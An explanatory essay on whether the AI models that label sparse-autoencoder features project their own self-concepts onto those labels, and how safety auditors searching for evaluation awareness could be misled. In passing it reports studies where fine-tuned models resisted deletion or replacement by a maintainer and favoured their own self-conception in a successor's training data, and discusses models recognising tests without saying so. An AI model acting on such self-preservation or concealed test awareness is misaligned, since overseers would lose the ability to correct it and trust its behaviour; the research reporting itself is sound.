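# Do explainer models project their own self-concepts onto the features they label?

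## How language models label features, and what projection means

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it runs. Inside a large language model is an enormous quantity of unlabeled numbers, and since 2023 researchers have used other language models to do much of the labeling. One model, the explainer, receives passages of text that strongly activate some internal part of another model, the target. The explainer then writes a short description of what the passages have in common, and that description becomes the part's label.

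Most explainers are general-purpose assistants, and their developers have trained them to describe themselves as AIs made by a particular company that lack feelings or are unsure whether they have any. Here, a model's "self-concept" means only the claims and assumptions about itself that it learned in training, and implies nothing about consciousness. Does an explainer use words such as "identity", "awareness" and "agency" more often than the target model's internals warrant, and if so, is its self-concept the reason?

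The answer matters to anyone who audits models for safety. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested would naturally start by searching its millions of feature labels for "awareness". But that search covers only the explainer's wording. The auditor gets a false alarm if the explainer labeled a feature for first-person pronouns "self-awareness", and misses a relevant feature if the explainer made the opposite mistake.

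This auditor is looking for what researchers call situational awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier definition, under which a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or is deployed for ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns tests, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also classifies it this way. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, which is why auditors want to look inside the model.

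### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. These numbers are called activations. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and much of the field works on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in that space. Researchers call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pairs this with a second hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If so, researchers can't identify the features by looking at each number separately.

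A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting them out. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector **x** as a combination of a few features out of many:

**x̂** = **b** + f₁(**x**)·**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)·**d**₂ + … + f_F(**x**)·**d**_F

Here **b** is a constant offset, each **d**ᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature responds, which is never negative and usually zero. Training minimises

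‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(**x**)·‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to use few of them. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features responded to a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never responded over a sample of ten million tokens. The method is still in use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Alibaba, released SAEs for three of the company's open Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

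Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each feature a direction and an index number, but no description in words. Feature 31164353 in the largest Claude SAE responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but someone had to read the text that activates it to find that out.

### One feature through the pipeline

Automated labelling began with neurons, the network's built-in units. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to write and then score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the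 same procedure to SAE features, which scored well above the alternatives tested, including random directions.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the labelling process with a real feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran ten million tokens of text through the target model, in stretches of 256, and recorded where each SAE feature responded. The example feature responded in fragments such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Passages like these are a feature's activating examples. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then received 40 activating examples of 32 tokens for each feature and a request for a short interpretation. The responding tokens were emphasised, and the strength of the response was written after each example. Its label for the example feature described prepositions and verbs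 of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, received the label and a mixture of other passages and had to pick out the ones on which the feature responds.

The team put the cost of labelling a million features at $200, so it is easy to see why people work this way.

The explainer saw only passages of text, some emphasis and a few numbers. It had no access to the target model's workings, so the wording of the label was its own. The choice of words hardly matters for a feature about going back. It matters more when the passages are lines spoken by a chatbot, because "assistant's reply", "first-person statement" and "self-awareness" would all more or less fit. Newer systems called verbalizers don't need the passages, since they are language models trained to read an activation directly and describe it in words.

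### Four ways to score a label

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares the four scores in common use.

- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the label how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
- Detection: the scorer judges whole passages, deciding from the label which ones activate the feature and which do not.
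- Fuzzing: the scorer receives passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks fall where the feature really responds.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly the label's concept appears in samples of natural text, and the score is high if the feature's strong activations occur only where the concept is present.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity in *FADE* to measure what simulation scores miss. They found many neurons whose labels had high simulation scores but low purity. When they kept only the top tenth by simulation score, average purity fell.

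### Why a good score does not make a label right

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gave the example in a 2024 write-up of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet a scorer using it will correctly flag every passage on which the feature responds. It would make mistakes only on passages that contain "stop" in other contexts, and a random sample of text contains very few of those.

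Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The simulation score in the OpenAI work used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random, so it would detect the error only if "2001" appeared in one of the random five. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 5*p* for small *p*. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the bad label gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

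Huang and colleagues also tested 300 real labels, drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI work, using sentences built to catch both kinds of error. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the sentences the neuron responded to. Among these top-scoring labels, the original score was almost uncorrelated with performance on the stricter test (−0.1). GPT-4 wrote these labels for neurons in 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current explainers and SAE features. The sampling problem still applies wherever the counterexamples come from random text.

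Better statistics help with part of this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics by making a correct concept too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Only five passed both checks. In the paper's toy example, a neuron responds to pets, and the overly broad label "animal" gets perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal.

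But their framework also shows that no choice of metric can distinguish between two labels that are true of exactly the same test passages. Each score they consider depends only on how strongly the unit responds to each input and whether the label's concept is present in that input, so both labels get the same score.

A label with a word like "awareness" in it can score well even if it names something that merely tends to accompany what the feature tracks. Suppose a feature responds to the stock phrases chatbots use to turn down a request, and the explainer labels it "the AI's awareness of its own limits". In ordinary text, nearly every such phrase comes from an AI talking about what it cannot do, so a scorer using the label will find the right passages and reject recipes and match reports. To expose the mistake, someone would have to supply passages that contain only the phrases or only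 an AI's awareness of its limits. Examples might be a human clerk who refuses a customer in the same words, or a robot in a novel who broods on its limits in quite different ones. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation.

A high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the label, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores also change with the choice of explainer.

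### Projection, and two things that look like it

A self-referential label refers to identity, awareness, agency or being an AI. Projection means that an explainer gives a feature such a label because of its own self-concept, when the feature's behaviour does not warrant it. Researchers can show that a label is unwarranted by studying the feature. To show that the explainer's self-concept produced the label, they must also vary the explainer, or what it assumes about itself, and see whether the label changes.

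Many self-referential labels are correct. Language models learn from text full of robots, chatbots and stories about machines becoming conscious, so we should expect them to have features for these things. To find such features, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "What is it like to be you?", noted which features responded most strongly, and removed those that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining features included one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, one for statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions, and one for fictional characters who realise that they are fictional. When the team set another feature, for dialogue and assistants, to a strongly negative value and asked the model who it was, the model answered that it was a person.

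An explainer that labeled features like these "AI" or "self-awareness" would be labeling them correctly. A raw count of such labels is therefore weak evidence of projection unless we know how many features deserve them. Correct labels are also easy to overinterpret. Templeton and colleagues caution that a response from a feature relating to self-awareness does not imply that the model is self-aware. The model might use the same feature to tell a user that it has no feelings.

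Other labels are wrong because of the passages the explainer received. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documented this before automated labelling of language models began. The researchers took single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the sentences that activated them most in four collections of text. In Quora questions, neuron 221 appeared to respond to song titles. In Wikipedia passages, it appeared to respond to historical events or to sentences that open with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people pulling documents and business cards out of pockets and bags. The team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The annotators were human, so no AI's self-concept could have influenced the results.

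The same thing happens with SAE features and machine explainers. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, while examples spread evenly over the whole range of strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much. For self-referential labels, the source of the text is the bigger concern. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists one set of labels for Llama 3.1 8B whose examples came partly from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. There, a feature for apologies will activate mostly on an AI assistant apologising, and a human reading the same passages might well write "AI assistant" too. Using different passages would correct that error. Projection should persist when the passages change, but weaken when a different explainer writes the labels. Nobody has yet published an experiment that measures projection directly.

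## How an explainer's self-concept could reach a label

Projection can happen only if what a model has learned to say about itself affects what it writes about other things. Several teams have changed a model's self-concept and recorded what else changed. Their results make such an effect plausible, at least for some self-concepts and tasks.

### Changing what a model takes itself to be

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, gave five open-weight models new definitions of "I". The definitions were the model's weights (its trained parameters), its running process, its whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. They wrote 100 questions about identity, which Claude models paraphrased into 1,200 and answered in line with each definition. The answers covered only what the model is and when it would cease to exist. Another Claude model checked that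 they contained no preferences, intentions, value judgments or claims about consciousness.

The 25 fine-tuned models then faced decisions that never came up in training. In one set of scenarios, a maintainer proposed to end or replace one part of the model's deployment, with no loss of performance. Models that identified with their weights rejected deleting those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The equivalent increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to accept changes to the parts they did not identify with, so they had not become more resistant to change in general.

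Another scenario put the model in charge of training data for its successor. The data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different self-conception, and the model could leave them equal or raise one group to half the total. Depending on the self-conception, the models boosted their own in 67% to 88% of responses. This is the result closest to labelling, because a model's view of itself affected how it treated another model. (The warm start of natural language autoencoders, a kind of verbalizer, raises a related worry.)

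These results are all multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions, from a single training run per variant. Some baselines also rest on few decisions. The original gpt-oss-120b, for example, reached a decision about deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 responses. The effect is also narrow, which is a bigger problem for the projection hypothesis. If a self-concept only changes decisions about the thing the model identifies with, it has no obvious way to affect the label of a pronoun feature in another network.

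*The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained models to claim to be conscious, which changed a part of the self-concept more relevant to words like "awareness". According to Hao and Ho, that was enough to produce linked preferences about shutdown, deletion of weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Neither team asked a model to label features.

Instructions can change a model's self-concept without training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. In the ChatGPT web interface, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's on 98% of the words. Through the API, the channel for automated requests, the figure was 53%, which is about chance. The researchers suspected that the API version lacked information about which model it was,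 so they added a line of instructions. Telling the model that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, while telling it that it was Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2%. "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name can't by itself explain the preference.

This task resembles labelling in that the model chooses words to go with things. However, it measures favouritism, and there is no reason to expect an explainer to describe a feature too favourably. The API result also suggests that the strength of an explainer's self-concept may depend on how researchers run the model.

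Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found something similar with the chat template, the hidden markers that show a chat model whose turn it is to speak. Without the template, tuned models mostly lost their trained self-descriptions and behaved like models that had never had chat training. The template made more difference than any rewording Šekrst tried. Explainers that work as chat assistants have the template, so their self-concept is presumably available while they write labels, but they may not use it. When Šekrst asked a tuned model to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. Even when the request was to write as a fictional AI, only 12 of 25 entries contained AI-style material. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger assistants with much more tuning might behave differently.

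### Does a model's view of itself spread to other things?

The most relevant evidence comes from Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*. They asked three small chat models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds, then repeated the questions after two changes to the models' activations. The first removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which also weakened the models' denials of having a mind. The second added a "consciousness" direction, which the team found by comparing activations on text where an AI affirms being conscious and text where it denies it. The last column of the table gives the average answers of 500 US residents.

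| What the models rated | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

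The models' ratings of themselves and of chatbots rose together and did not differ significantly in any condition. We would expect this sort of pattern if projection is real, because a model that rates itself as having more of a mind would also rate similar systems that way.

But the models may have been answering "about 7" to any question about minds, without using their view of themselves to judge anything else. That would produce nearly the same numbers, since every rating in the fourth column lies between 6.8 and 7.6, including the one for humans, which started there. The models kept their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the change didn't simply break them. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether the models' claims about themselves cause the other changes. The unmodified models rated chatbots and technology almost exactly as people did,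 so these results give no sign that ordinary chat models attribute too much mind to machines.

### The explainer's prior

Suppose that a self-concept does affect how a model describes other things. A simple way to model its effect on a label is to treat labelling as a guess that combines the evidence with what the explainer already expected. By Bayes' rule,

P(label | examples) ∝ P(examples | label) × P(label)

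The left side is the probability that the explainer gives a feature this label after reading its activating examples. It is proportional to (∝) the product of P(examples | label) and P(label). P(examples | label) measures fit, or how likely these examples would be if the label were right. P(label) is the prior, or how likely the explainer was to choose the label before reading the examples, and this is the term a self-concept would affect.

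Here is an invented case. A feature responds to first-person statements, and the explainer is choosing between that label and "self-awareness". The examples favour "first-person statements" by 3 to 1, but the explainer's prior favours "self-awareness" by 4 to 1. The odds of the wrong label against the right one are then

(1 × 4) : (3 × 1) = 4 : 3

so the explainer chooses "self-awareness" with probability 4/7, or 57%, even though the evidence points the other way. Now suppose that the examples favour the right label by 30 to 1. With the same prior, the odds become 4 to 30, and the wrong label's probability falls to 12%. If the explainer always writes its most probable label, the contrast is sharper still, since it gets the first feature wrong every time and the second one right every time.

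More examples help only if they fit the right label better than the wrong one. Suppose the explainer reads 40 passages and each is independent evidence. If every passage favours the right label by 2.8%, the combined odds are 1.028⁴⁰, or about 3 to 1, as in our first case. At 10% per passage, they are about 45 to 1, and the wrong label's probability drops to 8%. But passages that fit both labels equally well leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. For example, a chatbot saying "I am a language model and I can't see images" is making a first-person statement and also, on a loose reading, displaying self-awareness.

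An explainer's self-concept is therefore most likely to distort its labels for ambiguous features. No plausible prior would make an explainer label the Golden Gate Bridge feature "self-awareness". The risk is greatest for features that activate when a chatbot talks about itself, which are also the features an auditor searching for "awareness" is most likely to examine.

Two papers bear on how well the formula describes real language models. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses the same product to score hypotheses in plain language, with a prior that favours short descriptions. This is a precedent for the mathematics, but the paper models how people learn, using a language model to supply the candidate hypotheses. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) models how children work out the rules of a puzzle box. It also offers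 a hint about language models themselves, because the one that proposed the rules seemed to have "a fairly restrictive prior over hypotheses".

There is a more direct measurement in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026). The final layer of a language model turns activations into scores for the next token, and the researchers found a direction there that tracks how common each token was in the training text. They interpret a model's reliance on this direction as an exponent λ on the prior. If we borrow that idea for labels, the formula becomes

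P(label | examples) ∝ P(examples | label) × P(label)^λ

With λ = 1, nothing changes. With λ = ½, the explainer's 4 to 1 preference shrinks to 2 to 1, and the probability of the wrong label in the first case falls from 57% to 40%. The researchers also found that training a model to reason reduces its reliance on word frequency, so explainers that reason before they answer might be less prone to this kind of error. This is a guess, because a preference for common tokens is much simpler than a preference for certain labels. Word frequency also wouldn't favour "self-awareness", which is not a common word.

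Nobody has measured the prior odds that any explainer gives to "self-awareness". The 4 to 1 figure illustrates the mechanism, and an explainer could have such odds for reasons unrelated to its self-concept.

### Other causes of the same symptom

Example texts drawn heavily from chats can put "AI" into a label whatever the explainer's self-concept, as with the apologies in chatbot conversations. They change how well the label fits the examples without changing the explainer's prior. Šekrst counted the stock phrases in which AIs deny being conscious and found them almost absent from the huge text collections used for the first stage of training, but dense in the small set of example dialogues used to turn the model into an assistant. In novels and letters, nearly every "I" refers to a person, so the evidence against an AI label is strong. Many refer to an AI in chatbot logs, where the evidence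 may be close to even.

The choice of text accounted for half of the variance in labels' detection scores for one of the two models that van der Ben and colleagues tested. But none of their four text collections was a set of chatbot conversations, so we don't know how much using such conversations would affect the scores.

**Wording in the labelling prompt.** *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels written by language models are "highly sensitive to the given prompt" and can be too general or too specific. A prompt that tells the explainer it is looking inside an AI's mind, or that includes a sample label about an assistant's beliefs, could therefore produce self-referential labels. It would push every explainer that received it toward such labels, whatever the explainer's self-concept.

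The prompt's effect on labels is hard to separate from projection, because a prompt can also change the explainer's self-concept. Lehr and colleagues showed that one line beginning "You are" can reverse a model's word choices. If self-referential labels become more common when a labelling prompt opens by telling the explainer that it is an AI assistant, the prompt has caused the increase, but it may have done so by changing the self-concept.

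**Anthropomorphic vocabulary.** People write that a thermostat "knows" the temperature and that a chess program "wants" the centre. Language models learn to write from such text and could pick up the habit long before anyone trains them as assistants. In Šekrst's diary result, a model that had been through assistant training still described a human day, which shows how persistent human ways of writing can be. Machine learning jargon adds terms such as "agent" and "self-attention". An explainer that calls a feature "the model's awareness of the user's goal" may only be writing the way engineers do.

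Each of these could produce the same labels as projection, and more than one could affect the same label. An experiment would have to vary them one at a time, as the section on testing a suspect label describes.

### Explainers that deny having an inner life

An explainer's self-concept could also lead to too few self-referential labels, because many assistants have learned to deny being aware of anything. In a reversed version of the invented case, the feature does track an AI's recognition of its own situation. The examples favour "self-awareness" by 3 to 1, but the explainer's prior is 4 to 1 against the word, so the wrong label again gets 57%.

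A model that denies having feelings can still recognise a story about a robot that has them and label it correctly. The denial would lead an explainer to under-label only if it also affected how the model describes things other than itself.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) offers some evidence that how a model describes itself is related to what it chooses to write about. DeTure asked 115 models what creative writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment, had them respond to it, and then asked about the quality of their thinking as they wrote. Models chose a theme related to consciousness in 31% of the conversations where they denied having preferences and 53% of the others. DeTure argues that denial training suppresses the vocabulary of consciousness but not the interest in it, since models that denied having preferences often chose themes such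 as thresholds, archives and erasure. If explainers did something similar, they might describe a relevant feature in roundabout terms that a search for "awareness" would miss.

The comparison shows only a correlation, though, and the same training could reduce both the claims of preference and the choice of theme. DeTure, an independent researcher who campaigns against denial training, also used language models to classify the answers.

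The survey is more useful for showing how much explainers might differ. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family denied having preferences or experience in 82% to 95% of conversations, while Meta's Llama family, which includes the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, almost never did. The denial rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 5% on the first question to 85% on the last. If denial affects labels, the choice of explainer could change both the direction and size of the error.

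There is stronger evidence that denial can suppress correct reports, though it concerns models' reports about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, MIT and elsewhere added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B detected one in 10.8% of trials. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it did so in 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

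The team then tried to change the self-concept more directly by training five models to prefer answers claiming some functional counterpart to feelings over answers denying it. Detection improved in all five, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional mostly produced false alarms, so tone doesn't explain the improvement. The models had usable information about their own activations, and their habit of denying any counterpart to feelings kept some of it out of their answers. An explainer reads passages about another model instead of reporting on its own activations, but it could lose correct labels in the same way.

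An explainer might also under-label features that have nothing to do with AI. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that chat models attribute less mind to animals than people do. The later ratings show the same gap, with 4.04 for the models against 6.25 for people. An explainer with that tendency might label a feature for animals pursuing goals "animal movement", and an auditor looking for features related to agency would miss it.

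Denial could even make one kind of self-referential label more common and another less common. The standard denial begins "As an AI", so a model that learns it also learns to mention being an AI. Such an explainer might use "AI assistant" too often and "awareness" too rarely, and a combined count of the two could look normal.

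## Deciding which labels count as self-referential

Measuring projection requires sorting self-referential labels by what they mean, because a combined count can hide opposite errors. The sorting rules must be clear enough that two people would sort the labels the same way. There is no standard scheme, so the one below is a proposal.

### Three classes of label

| Class | What the label means | Invented example | What would justify it |
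|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human selfhood | The text is about a person's self, identity, awareness or agency | "people reflecting on who they are" | Activating examples about people's selves |
| 2. AI text | The text is about an AI, addressed to one or written by one | "an assistant describing its abilities" | Activating examples of that kind, and no response to similar text about people |
| 3. The target's own state | The target model itself has some state, ability or intention | "the model knows it is being tested" | Experiments on the target as well as activating examples |

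Coders first read the label alone. If it would be false unless the target model had the state or intention it describes, they put it in class 3. Otherwise, they put it in class 2 if it describes the text as containing an AI. They put any remaining label that describes the text as being about selfhood in class 1. Fictional people count as people. Labels that only name words or grammar, such as "first-person pronouns", belong to no class. Coders mark a label "unclear" if its class depends on whose state it describes and the wording doesn't make that clear.

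The test for class 3 is necessary because people use "the model" loosely. One label on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, refers to "the model's self-description phrase", meaning the words "As a large language model". The label would still fit if a novelist typed that phrase, so it belongs in class 2. "Sentences where the model talks about itself", which GPT-5-mini wrote for another feature on Neuronpedia, also belongs in class 2. A label such as "the model's awareness that it is a language model" would belong in class 3.

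Coders read the activating examples only after that, to decide whether the examples justify the label. Keeping this judgment separate stops a coder from putting a label in class 3 just because it looks far-fetched.

To find out whether the rules work, two people can code the same labels independently. Their raw agreement will look better than it is, since most labels belong to no class. If each coder put 95% of the labels in no class at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

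κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders agreed on 96% of labels and p_e were 0.90, κ would be (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6, much lower than the raw agreement.

### Why counting keywords doesn't work

Searching the labels for words like "identity" would return some that belong in different classes and some that belong in none, though it would be much quicker. A search for "identity" would return both a label about AI text ("language model identity", which Neuronpedia gives for a feature of Google's Gemma 3) and one about human selfhood ("references to identity and self-perception", for a feature of GPT-2 Small). A search for "introspection" would return "Python introspection functions", which belongs to no class. Neuronpedia gives that label for a feature of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that makes the model more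 likely to write "dir", "locals" and "vars", which are commands for listing what a program contains.

Keywords also miss some features with vague labels. One feature on Neuronpedia has the short label "varied text sources" and a longer one identifying the stock phrase "As an AI language model". Another has the short label "information and questions" and a longer one describing an assistant that explains its role and guidelines. If the longer labels are right, both features belong in class 2, but a keyword search of the short labels would miss them. An explainer could therefore appear free of projection just because its labels are vague.

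Even an accurate count of each class would not measure projection. Suppose one explainer gives class 2 labels to 5% of features and another gives them to 2%. If 5% of the features really do respond to AI text, the explainer with more such labels may be right about all of them, while the other is missing more than half. Only an unwarranted label can be evidence of projection, and even that may have another cause. (Comparing explainers properly also takes some statistics, which the next section covers.)

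### Human selfhood, or just a turn of phrase?

The Neuronpedia features in this section are examples chosen because their labels raise useful questions, so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of label is.

For each feature, Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the feature most strongly pushes the target model to write next. These promoted tokens can cast doubt on a label, but they are weaker evidence than activating examples because they show what tends to follow the text that activates the feature, not the text itself.

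On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5-turbo labels the GPT-2 Small feature "phrases related to self-identity and self-awareness", and GPT-4o-mini's label is about identity and self-perception. Both labels are class 1. OpenAI never trained GPT-2 as an assistant, so the feature can't be an assistant's representation of itself. The promoted tokens include "supposed", "gonna", "destined", "going" and "doing", which all readily follow a form of "to be", as in "what I'm supposed to do" or "where we're going". The feature may track a grammatical construction that is common when people talk about who they are. The two explainers' agreement adds little support for their labels, since both are OpenAI models and used the same labelling method.

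Something similar may have happened with another GPT-2 feature. A Neuronpedia user described it by listing phrases such as "who we are", "man he was" and "what it is", while GPT-4-turbo labeled it "identifiers or pronouns related to self or personhood". "What it is" has nothing to do with personhood, so GPT-4-turbo's label is unwarranted if the user's list is accurate.

But people also use such words. For a GPT-2 neuron that apparently responds to phrases like "who they are", one Neuronpedia user described the grammar, another wrote "authenticity", and a third wrote "identity", as did GPT-4-turbo. So an explainer doesn't need an AI's self-concept to come up with "identity".

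In one case, we can tell which wording is right without reading any examples. Neuronpedia has two labels for a feature from an SAE that reads GPT-2's activations before the first layer. GPT-3.5-turbo's label refers to "the concept of 'Self'", and GPT-4o-mini's to "occurrences of the word 'self' and its variations". At that point, the activations depend only on the current token and its position, so the feature can't distinguish between the "self" in a psychology book and the "self" in "self-raising flour". It can only track the word, so "concept" is unwarranted.

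It is harder to tell which label is right for features deeper in a network. GPT-4o-mini labelled one Gemma 3 feature on Neuronpedia with the phrase "self-awareness and emotional understanding", while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "pronouns or self-reference". The choice of explainer therefore determines whether this feature has a class 1 label or a label in no class. The promoted tokens include the Dutch word for "self" and an archaic English spelling of it, which suggests the feature concerns pronouns such as "myself". They also include a Chinese phrase meaning "as a", which could begin "as a teacher" or "as an AI".

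Some class 1 labels seem justified. A Neuronpedia entry for a feature in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes the working that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced when labeling it. The working quotes some of the feature's activating examples, including "part of me thought", "my online-shopping-self" and a complaint about what the writer's brain has been doing. It proposes "personal statements and introspection" before giving the final label, "self statements or expressions". The final label is clumsily worded, but it fits these examples because the writers are describing parts of themselves.

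### Labels about AI

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled a Llama 3.3 70B feature "fictional AI assistant". GPT-5's label for the same feature, also on Neuronpedia, describes cues of chatbot roleplay, especially prompts that address an AI and the header markers that open an assistant's turn. Both labels are class 2, and the promoted tokens, which include "AI", "artificial", "entity" and "machine", support that. The labels differ on whether the feature is specific to fiction. The mention of header markers matters more, because every chat contains them, whatever the topic. If the markers alone activated the feature, "AI assistant" would describe the usual setting of the text rather than what the feature tracks.

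"Language model identity" is more straightforward. The Gemma 3 feature's longer label describes passages where an assistant says it is a language model and explains its abilities, limits and training. The promoted tokens include "chatbot" and "OpenAI". This looks like a correct class 2 label, but anyone who treated the word "identity" as a sign of projection would count it as an error.

Class 2 is broad, so two labels for the same feature can both belong in it and still describe different things. For another feature, Neuronpedia lists one label about an assistant introducing itself and one about any long, bulleted reply from an assistant. An auditor would care about the difference, but the scheme does not record it.

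Explainers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook self-reference. For another Gemma 3 feature on Neuronpedia, the activating examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite quotes in its reasoning include "I'm Gemma, a large language model", with the strongest response on "model" each time. But the promoted tokens were mostly symbols from web templates. The explainer gave these more and more weight, and by the end it was considering labels about the word "model" in templated code, despite having examples of a model introducing itself. Some of the other examples had nothing to do with AI, including a database query and a Californian certificate, so this feature may not have a tidy label.

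### Labels that don't say whose state they describe

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled another Llama 3.3 70B feature "will not lie". If the label describes Llama, it is reassuring and belongs in class 3. But the feature's promoted tokens on Neuronpedia are mostly forms of "say" and "admit". People write "I won't lie" or "not going to lie" before giving a blunt opinion, often followed by "I have to say" or "I must admit". The feature may respond to these phrases, in which case the label is a quotation and belongs in no class. Coders should mark it "unclear". Features labeled "deception" raise the same problem, and misreading them would matter more in an audit.

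The label of a feature for the word "thought" offers a rare look at how such wording arises, because Neuronpedia saved the explainer's entire reasoning as the label. One activating example was "Thought: you should always think about what to do", from a prompt that tells AI agents where to write their reasoning. Another came from roleplay rules that asked for thoughts in double asterisks. The explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, identified the word "thought" as the strongest signal. It then moved on to "internal thoughts" and "internal monologue", reasoning that "internal" made the label more specific.

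Nothing in those examples is internal to Llama, but an auditor who saw "internal monologue" in a list of labels could easily think it meant the model's private reasoning.

This still isn't good evidence of projection. "Internal monologue" is an ordinary English phrase, and the labelling instructions may have contributed to the label. Neuronpedia says the method relies more on the explainer's intelligence than on detailed directions. The explainer sees 24 tokens around the feature's strongest response and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. The rules it repeats in its working suggest that it is told to be specific and to find a pattern instead of listing tokens. Those rules might lead an explainer to turn a word into a concept, whatever self-concept it has and even if it has none.

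### What was active when Claude answered questions about itself

Templeton and colleagues list twelve features that they found when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself. None of the descriptions belongs in class 3, even though these features look like the best candidates for it.

Four features are class 2: robots called "he" or "she", artificial beings such as androids, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. The feature for characters who discover that they are fictional is class 1. The other seven belong to no class. They cover insincere replies like "I'm fine", ghosts and souls, being trapped, first-person pronouns, reported speech, negation, and employees doing service work.

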